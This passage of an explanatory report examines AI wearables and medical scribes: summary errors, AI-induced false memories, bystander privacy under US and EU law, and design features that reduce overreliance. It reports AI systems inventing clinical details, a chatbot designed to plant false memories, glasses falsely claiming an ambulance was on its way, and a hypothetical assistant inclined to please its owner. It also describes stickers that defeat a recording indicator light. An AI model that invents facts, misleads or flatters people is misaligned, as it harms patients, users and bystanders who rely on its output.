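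The watch also summarised a therapy session that Cox's partner had at home. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports that the partner read the summary and said it was inaccurate. If Cox had read it alone, he would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

Apple says the watch sends encrypted audio to the owner's phone, which transcribes it and cuts the transcript to less than half its length by removing filler words, repetition and signs of tone. A model on Apple's servers then writes a brief summary of the shortened text. An error can enter at any of these steps, but the wearer sees only the summary. For example, removing signs of tone could make a sarcastic "I'd love to" look like a sincere offer.

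The summaries also don't label who said what. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, reports that Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, complained that her watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of her life. A wearer can easily spot that kind of mistake on the same day, but a week later, a summary of a radio discussion about mortgages could look like a conversation they had forgotten.

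Amazon's Bee wristband keeps a transcript as well as a summary, which should make checking easier. But TechCrunch's review *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable* (2026) found that the summaries were fairly good while the transcripts could be "a bit of a mess". If a garbled transcript disagrees with a fluent summary, the wearer can't easily tell which one is wrong.

### Draft notes in the clinic

These reviews give examples of errors but can't show how common they are. Better evidence comes from medical scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft a note for the doctor to edit and sign. Doctors are in a better position to catch errors than most wristband owners because they took part in the conversation, know the subject and are responsible for what they sign.

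Scribes seem to save some time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 238 doctors used one of two scribes or worked as usual for two months. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which probably limited the savings.

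Scores for burnout and workload improved modestly with both scribes, but the doctors knew whether they had one, so their expectations may have affected these ratings. In a second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, scribes saved about 22 minutes a day and reduced exhaustion, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 13 studies of scribes, found that the evidence had limited certainty overall. The range of effects predicted for a new setting included no reduction in burnout.

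The errors in scribes' notes resemble those in the consumer reviews.

| Kind of error | What happened | What the draft note recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | Someone mentioned nebivolol, a heart drug | "Patient reports no fun" (in Dutch) |
| Wrong person | The patient's spouse took anxiety medication | The patient took it |
| Plan recorded as done | Reception still had to arrange a heart tracing | The clinic did the tracing that day |
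| Option recorded as a decision | The doctor offered a choice of two antibiotics | The doctor prescribed both |
| Invention | The doctor said an examination was impossible by phone | An examination found a rash |
| Omission | The patient answered a question about allergies | A prescription, with no mention of allergies |

The example of the misheard drug comes from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report on one clinic's experience. The example of the spouse's medication comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), and the other examples come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

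Two of these errors resemble the one in the wristband's task list, where "I'll see whether I can" became a commitment. Clinicians seem to correct overconfident wording fairly often. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of a draft, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This finding doesn't show how many overconfident sentences they left unchanged.

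Fox and colleagues estimated how common errors are by running 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then compared the 5,898 most important candidates with the transcripts and tried to refute each one. After a third model settled disagreements, 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, which may explain some invented names and dates. When those were excluded, 24.8% of the notes contained at least one finding.

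Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 findings they checked between them, but they also judged all 13 of the candidate errors they saw that the models had rejected to be real. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error that someone points out to them. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewing models were.

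The software sometimes filled gaps in the recording with invented details. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. When another patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, a scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That patient had chest pain, so the error could have led a doctor to withhold a useful drug. Invented details look the same on the page as correct ones. A wristband in a noisy restaurant would miss far more words than a scribe in a consulting room.

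Taylor and colleagues asked 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, to assess some of the notes a scribe had drafted from their real visits. The doctors usually did this on the day of the visit. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something invented, and 9.3% included or misattributed something by accident. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it.

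The doctors rated their own visits hours later and did not systematically compare them with a transcript, so they could easily have missed something that both they and the scribe had left out. They were also volunteers who knew they were looking for errors, so they may have read more carefully than usual.

According to separate figures from the scribe's maker, the doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Leaving a note untouched isn't necessarily careless, since doctors had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they assessed. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of checking, because correcting a wrong dose may take only one word, and a doctor could rewrite every sentence for style without noticing the error.

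*From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that published studies haven't measured whether clinicians catch errors in the drafts. Researchers could test this by planting errors in notes from simulated visits and counting how many remain after doctors sign them.

Uncorrected errors can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026) explain in *AI Scribe Safety* that people and software copy, summarise and reuse a note after a doctor signs it. A worn assistant could spread an error in a similar way by adding a mistaken summary to its owner's memory profile. If the woman's wristband wrongly recorded that she usually drives her father to appointments, it might offer her as his driver again next month.

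### When the summary becomes the memory

The woman might read "Drive Dad to hospital" and come to remember agreeing to it. Her memory would then be useless as a check, because it would partly come from the summary. Two experiments suggest that AI can alter memories, although neither tested summaries of people's own conversations.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some were then interviewed by a language-model chatbot, which included a false detail in five of its questions and reinforced mistaken answers. This group formed more than three times as many false memories as a group that had no interview, and about 1.7 times as many as a group that answered the same misleading questions in a written survey. The chatbot misled people on 36.4% of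 the misleading questions, and they had about as many false memories a week later.

The comparison with the survey better measures the chatbot's own influence, because misleading questions can distort memory without any AI. The chatbot was also designed to mislead, whereas a device's summary contains no leading questions and may be mostly true. But a wearer has no particular reason to doubt a summary of her own lunch.

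In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs and, after an unrelated task, either the same photographs or versions that AI had altered or animated. AI-edited images increased false memories. Videos made from edited images had the largest effect, producing about twice as many false memories as the unaltered photographs. This could matter for camera glasses if the owner's phone removes a guest from a party picture while enhancing it.

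### Keep the audio or delete it?

Apple says it deletes the audio as soon as the software has processed it, so there is no recording for anyone to share or demand. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasts this with devices that record whole conversations. Deletion protects the wearer and the people nearby, but it makes it harder for the wearer to check a summary.

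| What the device keeps | How the woman could check her supposed promise |
|---|---|
| Audio | Replay it and hear "I'll see whether I can" |
| Full transcript, as on Bee | Search for "Dad", and hope the software heard the sentence correctly |
| The last 15 seconds as text, as in Apple's Live Rewind | Read it at lunch, if she pressed the button in time |
| Brief summary, as in Siri Recap | Ask her brother |

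Siegler writes that Bee can also make recordings, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it doesn't store audio.

Apple advises people to confirm important information with those involved or with another reliable source. The woman could do this with a text message. It works less well in a quarrel, when the other person may also have forgotten or may have a reason to misremember. If her brother also wears a recorder, the two summaries might match only because similar software made the same mistake.

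A summary could also have too much influence in an argument with someone who has no record. Siri Recap lets owners edit their summaries, so the brother could show his sister one he had edited to say she promised to drive. Without the audio, she couldn't show that he had changed it.

A recording of the therapy session would have been the best way for Cox's partner to prove the summary wrong, but it would also have been much more intrusive than a vague and inaccurate summary. Deleting the audio seems clearly better in that case, though both people might prefer to keep it after a conversation about who will take an elderly man to hospital.

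Keeping audio for a short time would reduce the risk, but only for people who check promptly. If the wristband deleted its audio after two days, the recording of Monday's lunch would be gone by Thursday. Keeping the audio longer wouldn't help with mistakes that the wearer never suspects, and few people would replay a whole day to look for them.

Recordings help researchers find such mistakes. Fox and colleagues could identify the invented examination because they had a transcript of the phone call. In the finished note, it looked like any other examination. If makers of wearable devices keep only summaries, outsiders will find it much harder to measure how often those summaries are wrong in daily life.

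A camera can reduce errors by capturing what people don't say aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong (about 2%), and only 10 of those errors were omissions. But a wearable that did the same would need to film more of the people around its owner.

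### Is a flawed record better than none?

People also keep poor records. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by the maker of an AI scribe, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes for the same visits.

*AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (University of Washington, 2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in every case. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

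The clinicians in that study worked from a recording, with no patient in front of them. In a real clinic, a doctor must either type while listening or write the note later from memory. Doctors quoted in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) said that scribes reduced the slips they made when taking notes while listening, though some also reported that scribes invented diagnoses and examination findings. The study using recordings therefore probably overstates how much better doctors' everyday notes are than AI scribes' notes.

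Most people take no notes at lunch, so without a wristband's summary they would often have only their memory to rely on. Suppose the woman makes 20 promises in a month and would forget 4 of them. Her wristband lists 18 of the 20, including 3 of the 4 she would have forgotten, and adds 2 she never made.

| What she uses | Promises she misses | Invented promises on her list |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 4 | 0 |
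| The list alone | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 2, which she may recognise as wrong |

Even with the list alone, she misses fewer promises, although she may run two pointless errands. Using both the list and her memory works best, because she remembers one promise that the list left out and has a chance of noticing the two promises she never made. She keeps that advantage only if she still tries to remember what she has agreed to instead of leaving it to the wristband.

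## What do these devices capture, and can bystanders refuse?

The woman with the wristband chose to record her lunch, but her brother didn't choose to be recorded and may not have noticed the band. People near a device often have a legal right to object, especially in Europe. But the right is hard to use, because they first have to notice the device and realise it is recording them.

### Where a picture goes

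Suppose a man wearing camera glasses visits a friend and asks his assistant to name the plant on her windowsill. The camera also captures her son at the table and a bank letter beside him. The glasses send the picture through an app on the man's phone to a company's servers, where a model identifies the plant. The company may then keep the picture, show it to a human reviewer or use it to train a new model, while the friend knows only that her guest asked about a plant.

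In September and October 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested six pairs of AI camera glasses on sale in the Netherlands. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that every AI feature tested sent data to external servers, mostly outside the European Union. Users couldn't find out which AI models handled the data or which companies received it. One pair sent data to a server in China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore. The AP didn't publish the brands, so owners can't tell whether their glasses were among the six.

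The tests also found that glasses could record without the wearer's consent. Several pairs had a security flaw that let someone nearby control them without the owner's login. That person could take photos and videos, or copy ones that the owner hadn't yet moved to a phone. One pair also made a recording without its user noticing.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that some glasses can record background conversations that the wearer isn't part of.

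Some of this material reaches human reviewers, whom companies pay to label pictures and sound because models learn partly from human descriptions and corrections. Engadget's *Meta's AI display glasses reportedly share intimate videos with human moderators* relays an investigation by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, whose reporters spoke to reviewers in Kenya. The reviewers had seen people naked, on the toilet and having sex, as well as credit card numbers. Users of the AI in Meta's glasses must accept terms that let people review the data the glasses capture.

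The workers' accounts are good evidence that such footage reaches reviewers, but they don't show how often this happens. The UK's privacy regulator responded that smart glasses "should put users in control", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes wide open*. More control would help a wearer who doesn't want reviewers to see footage from his bathroom, but it would do less for his wife, who also uses it and never accepted any terms.

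If a device maker deletes the audio, as Apple and Amazon say they do, reviewers can't listen to it, but the transcript or summary can still contain what everyone present said.

AI training is the hardest use of footage to trace. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026), Theresia Crone, a law student and activist, says it is "really difficult to prove that your data was used for AI training". Even if a company deletes a photograph on request, it can't easily remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

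### Who agreed to what in a café

Imagine a woman wearing an AI pendant meets a friend in a café. The pendant transcribes their conversation. It also picks up a couple at the next table discussing their divorce and a waiter telling a colleague about his visa.

| Person | What they agreed to | How they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer | The maker's terms | Switch the pendant off |
| Her friend | Nothing, unless the wearer asked | Ask her to switch it off |
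| The couple | Nothing | Notice the pendant, then complain or move |
| The waiter | Nothing | Ask his employer to ban such devices |

The wearer can consent only for herself, but the pendant handles everyone's voice the same way. Her friend can object, if awkwardly, but the waiter has to serve the table even if a customer is wearing the pendant.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people can't effectively opt out of a recording. They would have to know about it, then approach the wearer and ask them to delete it. Many people would find that uncomfortable, and some would be afraid to. A woman who suspects a man of filming her, for example, may not want to start a conversation with him.

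In a January 2026 survey by the French regulator, CNIL, 67% of respondents saw smart glasses as a threat to privacy, according to *Smart glasses*, a leaflet from the Polish regulator, UODO. This general opinion doesn't show how many people would object to a particular wearer, since someone who holds it might not mind a cousin filming a birthday cake.

A venue can refuse on its customers' behalf. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* that several music venues banned the glasses after a man was caught filming women near the toilets at a Rotterdam festival. The AP has urged cafés and festivals to do the same through their house rules. Such a rule spares customers from having to confront wearers themselves. But staff have to recognise the glasses, and a customer whose only prescription lenses are in smart glasses can't easily leave them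 at the door.

Bystanders can also use a phone app called Nearby Glasses, which scans for Bluetooth signals from known makers. It can show that glasses are probably nearby, but not whether they are recording. It misses brands that aren't on its list and can mistake a virtual-reality headset for glasses. It also only helps bystanders who have already installed it, which people who have never heard of smart glasses are unlikely to have done.

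### A small white light

Makers of camera glasses rely mainly on a light to warn bystanders. On Meta's glasses, a white LED flashes whenever the wearer films or photographs something. This warning helps only if a bystander sees it, knows what it means and still has time to react.

In a survey by HateAid, a German group that campaigns against digital violence, 61% of adults didn't correctly recognise the LED as a recording signal. Soares also reports that 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid wants a ban on one of Meta's models, so it has an interest in the result. But the survey may overstate how many people would recognise the signal in practice, since people answering a question about an LED are already paying attention to it. If 39% of people would recognise the signal and half of the people nearby saw it in time, about one in five would know about the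 recording.

Regulators' tests also suggest that the light is a weak signal. The AP judged that only one of the six pairs it tested had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports that Hamburg's regulator found the light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sun, and visible only to people who stood close and looked straight at the frame.

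Wearers can also hide the light. Meta says the camera switches off if someone covers the LED, because a sensor there detects the loss of light. The Hamburg investigators got around this with stickers and paint that let in enough light for the sensor but hid the LED's light. They also found that the glasses checked for a cover only when a video began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover the light. In the AP's tests, all but one pair kept recording after the testers covered the light, although the manufacturers had said this shouldn't be possible.

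In July 2026 Meta announced that its glasses would disable the camera if they detected that someone had physically tampered with the light or destroyed it, and that it would remove ads and accounts on its platforms that sold such modifications. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* cites Digital Trends for both measures. They should deter people who drill out the LED, but may not stop someone with a sticker that fools the sensor. The same article mentions stickers on sale in China for 2 to 10 yuan, well under two dollars.

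An intact, uncovered light can stay dark while the camera is in use. *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the glasses' AI could use the camera to analyse the surroundings without triggering the recording light. CNIL, the French regulator, also notes in *Smart glasses* that some uses have no signal at all. So when the visitor asked about the plant, his friend might have looked at his glasses, seen no light and reasonably concluded that the camera was off.

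One remedy would be to light the LED whenever the camera is on, which works if the wearer only asks an occasional question. But if an assistant watches all day so that it can offer help unasked, the light would also be on all day. Bystanders would learn only that someone is wearing the glasses, not whether the device is saving their faces or discarding each picture after a second.

The EDPB's suggestions include brighter LEDs, sounds and voice cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*. A sound would warn bystanders who are blind or looking the other way, but deaf bystanders would still need the light. Samsung has discussed light and sound signals for its forthcoming glasses with South Korea's regulator, and claims that covering or damaging the LED will stop the camera immediately. Independent testers would need to check that claim, given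 what the AP found.

Pendants and wristbands are harder for bystanders to notice because they have no lens, and harder to avoid because a microphone can still record someone who turns her back.

### From a face to a name

Face recognition can find the name of a stranger in a photograph by measuring their face and comparing it with a collection of labelled faces. Someone can then use that name to look up the stranger's job or address.

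In late 2025, the Dutch journalist Alexander Klöpping demonstrated on television how he used AI glasses to identify strangers in the street and retrieve their names and professions, as Woodward (2025) describes in *AI glasses spark “RIP privacy” alarm in the Netherlands*. The demonstration shows that the technique can work, but viewers may not have seen any failed attempts.

In early June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put code for a face-recognition feature, NameTag, into the phone app for its glasses. The app was already on millions of phones. In *VICTORY*, an article for the digital rights advocacy group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) report that Meta removed the code within days, and they credit the public outcry.

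Face recognition code in an app doesn't prove that the feature works, and Hamburg's regulator found no face recognition when it tested the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. But removing the code doesn't show that Meta has dropped the idea either, since it could add code in any update or match faces on its own servers, where outside researchers can't look.

In July, *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* (Kimery, 2026) contrasted Meta's new anti-tampering measures with reports of continuous sensing and face recognition. By September, face recognition was a possibility for Meta's next glasses, according to *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026). Norway's digital minister said the government was looking for ways to regulate wearable cameras. It hadn't decided between limits on recording in public places and a full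 ban.

In late October, US senators asked Meta what it was doing about "serious" privacy risks from its AI glasses, as Dent (2026) reports in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*. Their letter may get Meta to disclose information, but it doesn't oblige the company to change anything. In Europe, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position, partly because of face recognition.

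A wrong name could be as harmful as a right one. Suppose glasses compare everyone a wearer passes with a large database and wrongly name one person in a thousand. A wearer who passes 500 people a day would see a wrong name about every two days, and a million such wearers would see 500,000 a day. Most would do no harm, but a shopkeeper might see a convicted thief's name beside an innocent customer's face. He would have no quick way to check it, and if he followed her round the shop, she wouldn't know why.

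### The café conversation in American law

In the United States, whether a recording is legal depends on the state and on who was talking. Under the federal Wiretap Act's *one-party consent* rule, people can record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant agrees, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. New York has a similar rule, so the woman could lawfully record her friend in a café there without telling her.

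The couple at the next table are in a different legal position because neither of them consented to the recording and the wearer wasn't part of their conversation. Federal law protects spoken words if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting them. The couple have a weak claim if they argue loudly enough for the whole room to hear, but a better one if they murmur and the pendant picks up words that a person in the wearer's chair couldn't have heard.

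About a dozen states have some form of *all-party consent*, which requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to being recorded. California's law covers "confidential" conversations, which exclude those in which people should expect someone to overhear or record them. The friend would therefore need to show that their corner of the café was private enough, and a judge might disagree. It also isn't clear how courts would apply that test as recorders spread. If half the customers wear pendants, a court could decide that people in cafés should expect to be recorded, and everyone would lose some protection.

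A few states have separate rules for *biometric* data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify someone. The best-known statute, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry but not ordinary recordings. A company must give written notice and get written consent before it collects this data, and people can sue if it doesn't. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule.

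If the pendant's software only transcribes speech in the café, the Illinois statute probably doesn't apply. If it builds a voiceprint of each speaker to label who said what, the maker would need written consent from the couple and the waiter. Summaries that don't label speakers can credit one person's words to another, but some ways of labelling speakers require collecting more sensitive data about people who never agreed to it.

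### The same café in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to individuals who use personal data for purely personal or household reasons. The European Data Protection Board's examples include sharing a photo only with a friend and using glasses for translation in a private setting. If the woman and her friend are gossiping and she keeps the transcript to herself, she may be exempt. If they are discussing a contract for work, she isn't exempt, so she must tell the others about the recording and have a lawful reason for making it.

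The exemption is narrow. The EDPB cites a 2014 case in which the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. A pendant that records other customers in a café seems closer to that camera than to a family album. The wearer also loses the exemption by posting the recording on a public account.

According to the AP's September guidance, filming other people with camera glasses is almost always illegal, though strictly personal use may be an exception. Nieuws.nl's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026) adds that people who are recognisable in a shot by chance also have a right to privacy.

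Even if the wearer is exempt, the company behind the device may not be. The GDPR puts most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the data. The EDPB considers that a provider may be a controller when it analyses a picture with other people in it to answer a wearer's question, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a pendant's audio. The EDPB also says that controllers shouldn't rely on wearers to inform bystanders, so a clause in the terms telling the woman to ask permission wouldn't be enough. But the company's only contact with the couple is through the pendant, so it probably couldn't inform them without a signal that they would notice and understand.

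National criminal law may also apply to a wearer, even when the GDPR does not. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private spoken words without permission.

### Advice, lawsuits and a change to the rules

On 19 November the AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, for reasons that went beyond privacy. In a simulated emergency, a tester asked one pair for advice on resuscitating someone, and the assistant replied several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports the regulator's warning that a user might believe this and not ring the emergency number. Another pair gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor. These are single failures in a small test, so they don't show how often the glasses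 give such answers, but someone trying to resuscitate a stranger would find it hard to check whether an ambulance was really coming.

The AP stopped short of calling for a ban, and in September the Dutch cabinet saw no reason for a general one. Three Dutch organisations have asked a court in Amsterdam to stop sales for as long as the glasses can record people secretly, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026). Two of them, Offlimits and The Firewall, argue that the glasses breach criminal laws protecting people from being filmed without consent, according to Darroch (2026), in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*. The third is the Consumentenbond, a consumer association. The proceedings also target EssilorLuxottica.

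| Where | What claimants or officials want | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | No sales of Meta's glasses, changes to existing pairs, and no AI training on recordings of people in the Netherlands | Hearing on 26 November, ruling due by 24 December |
| Berlin | Ray-Ban's online shop to tell buyers that they may be legally responsible for data about others | Consumer federation announced its suit on 24 November |
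| Germany | Meta to stop advertising that the same federation considers misleading | Federation has started proceedings |
| Germany | A sales ban on one Ray-Ban Meta model | HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August |
| Hamburg | No smart glasses on public transport or in swimming pools | State parliament adopted a motion on 2 September |

Meta told the Amsterdam court that it didn't design the glasses for secret filming and can't be held responsible for misuse. It also argued that a ban is a matter for politicians or the regulator. The first argument has some force when a wearer paints over the light, since people also misuse phones. It is weaker for AI features that use the camera with the light off, because the glasses work that way without any tampering.

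Germany already bans devices that are especially suited to covert recording. The agency that enforces the ban considers that it doesn't cover glasses with an indicator light. The light can therefore help keep the glasses legal, even though 61% of adults fail to recognise it. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has asked the federal government to extend the ban to any device technically able to record unnoticed, with an exception for people who use one because of a disability. The request has no legal force by itself.

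Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* reports that Meta faces a consumer class action in the United States over claims that it advertised privacy and user control but failed to protect people from surveillance. Such a case depends on what Meta promised its customers. Consumer law is less suited to complaints from bystanders, who bought nothing and may never have seen the advertisements.

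EU governments are backing changes to the GDPR that could make it easier to train AI on recordings from glasses. Their text names *legitimate interest* as a legal basis for AI training, which means a company doesn't need consent but has to weigh its own interests against those of the people in the data. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but the governments' version keeps only the GDPR's existing right, under which a company can sometimes carry on despite an objection. Sardeli told Soares that this would let companies continue training "without obstacles".

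That may overstate the change. The right to object would be weaker than the one the Commission proposed, but much like the one people have now. The EDPB has also set a strict test for training on bystanders' images, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. The difference between the two versions may matter little to the couple in the café, because people can't use either right if they don't know that a company has their voices.

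BNN Bloomberg carried reports in September that Meta was about to announce glasses without a camera. These would prevent secret filming but would still have a microphone.

### What blind and deaf wearers would lose

Restrictions would burden some people more than others. The G7 DPAs (2026), the data protection authorities of seven large economies, point out that smart glasses can warn people with poor peripheral vision about hazards and can also help with hearing. If a restaurant banned the glasses, a blind diner might lose the means to read the menu and find the exit, while a sighted diner would just have to take photographs with a phone.

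Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, has said that such benefits don't exempt the devices from EU law. But the law needn't treat every use of a camera alike. The blind diner needs an answer within a few seconds, but he doesn't usually need the company to keep the picture, show it to a reviewer or train on it. People in the background have much less to fear if the system discards the picture at once. If the phone or glasses could process the picture without sending it anywhere, the risk would be lower still.

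Models would probably describe blurred, badly framed photographs better if companies trained them on more pictures taken by blind people, but those pictures contain bystanders. A company could ask blind volunteers to collect pictures with the consent of everyone in them. That would be slower and produce fewer pictures from crowded streets, where help matters most.

Deaf wearers raise a different difficulty, because captions depend on other people's speech. A deaf woman at a dinner for eight can't follow the conversation unless her glasses process what everyone says. Requiring her to ask each guest for permission would make her negotiate for access that hearing guests already have. Captions that vanish after a few seconds would give her roughly what hearing people have. A saved transcript would give her more, so it seems fair to expect her to ask before keeping one, as anyone else at the table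 should.

### Objecting to a recording you don't know about

Privacy matters to oversight because a bystander may be the only person who can correct what a device has recorded. The GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it corrected or deleted. To do this, a couple recorded by someone's pendant in a café would have to notice the pendant, work out who made it, and write to the company before it deleted or reused the data.

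The company would then have to find the couple in its records. It might have a transcript with no names, stored under the account of the wearer, a woman they have never met. It could search for their voices, but that would mean making voiceprints of them and perhaps of everyone else in its recordings. The couple could instead give the time and place, but that would work only if the company also stored the wearer's location. A company that collects little about bystanders may therefore be unable to answer their requests, which is a reason to delete their words early rather than promise to find them on request.

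Suppose the software mixes up the two tables and records that the wearer's friend is getting divorced. The assistant might store this as a fact and, if it tends to please its owner, draw on it when she complains about her friend's moods. The wearer could read the summary and believe it, since people do keep divorces quiet. Her friend could easily correct it if she saw it. The couple would recognise their own conversation, but they left the café an hour ago and don't know it was recorded.

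## Which designs and rules keep people checking?

Bystanders can rarely correct what a device records, so most of the checking falls to the wearer. Designers can encourage wearers to check by making them think before they accept an answer, giving them something to check it against, or telling them when it's uncertain. Some of these designs reduce overreliance in experiments, but people tend to dislike the most effective ones, and nearly all the experiments took place at a computer. The EU's main rule on human oversight of AI doesn't apply yet and probably won't cover most consumer wearables when it does.

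### Answer first, or wait

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave people an AI's suggestions about nutrition. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), these steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

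Having users answer first would be easy to do by voice. When the baker asks how much baking powder to use, the assistant could ask for her guess before answering. If she says a teaspoon and it then tells her a tablespoon, the mismatch would give her a reason to check the recipe that she wouldn't have had from hearing "a tablespoon" alone. The question would take a few seconds. It would be useless if she had no idea of the answer, and annoying for a traveller who just wants a menu translated.

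Later tests of cognitive forcing are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing steps did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people use company documents and an AI's help to write answers to employees' questions. The forcing steps improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage when the AI invented something. Some people added the AI's conflicting text to their own correct answer. The baker can't do that because she has to choose one amount.

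A forcing step can also make people reject good advice. In an experiment with 400 people, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three ways of reducing overreliance. One gave advice that implied an answer without stating it, as an assistant could do by telling the baker that recipes usually take a teaspoon for every 125 grams of flour and leaving her to work out the amount. The others added a standing disclaimer or highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was high. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In some versions, people became more confident after a poor decision.

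### A passage to read or a reason to believe

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review that includes Bo and colleagues' experiment, separates features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it sound more authoritative. A link to a source is in the first group, while an explanation is often in the second because it can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. In one large experiment in the review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

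Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information by asking 162 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about articles on threatened animals. The questions covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third read an explanation written by an AI.

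| | Whole article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | About 26% | About 19% | About 60% |
| Right answers rejected | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

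(The first two rows are estimates, worked out from the overall acceptance and accuracy rates on the assumption that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.)

The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People who read the explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the whole article, and rejected hardly any right ones. People who read the matching paragraphs took less time and caught more errors, but also rejected more right answers.

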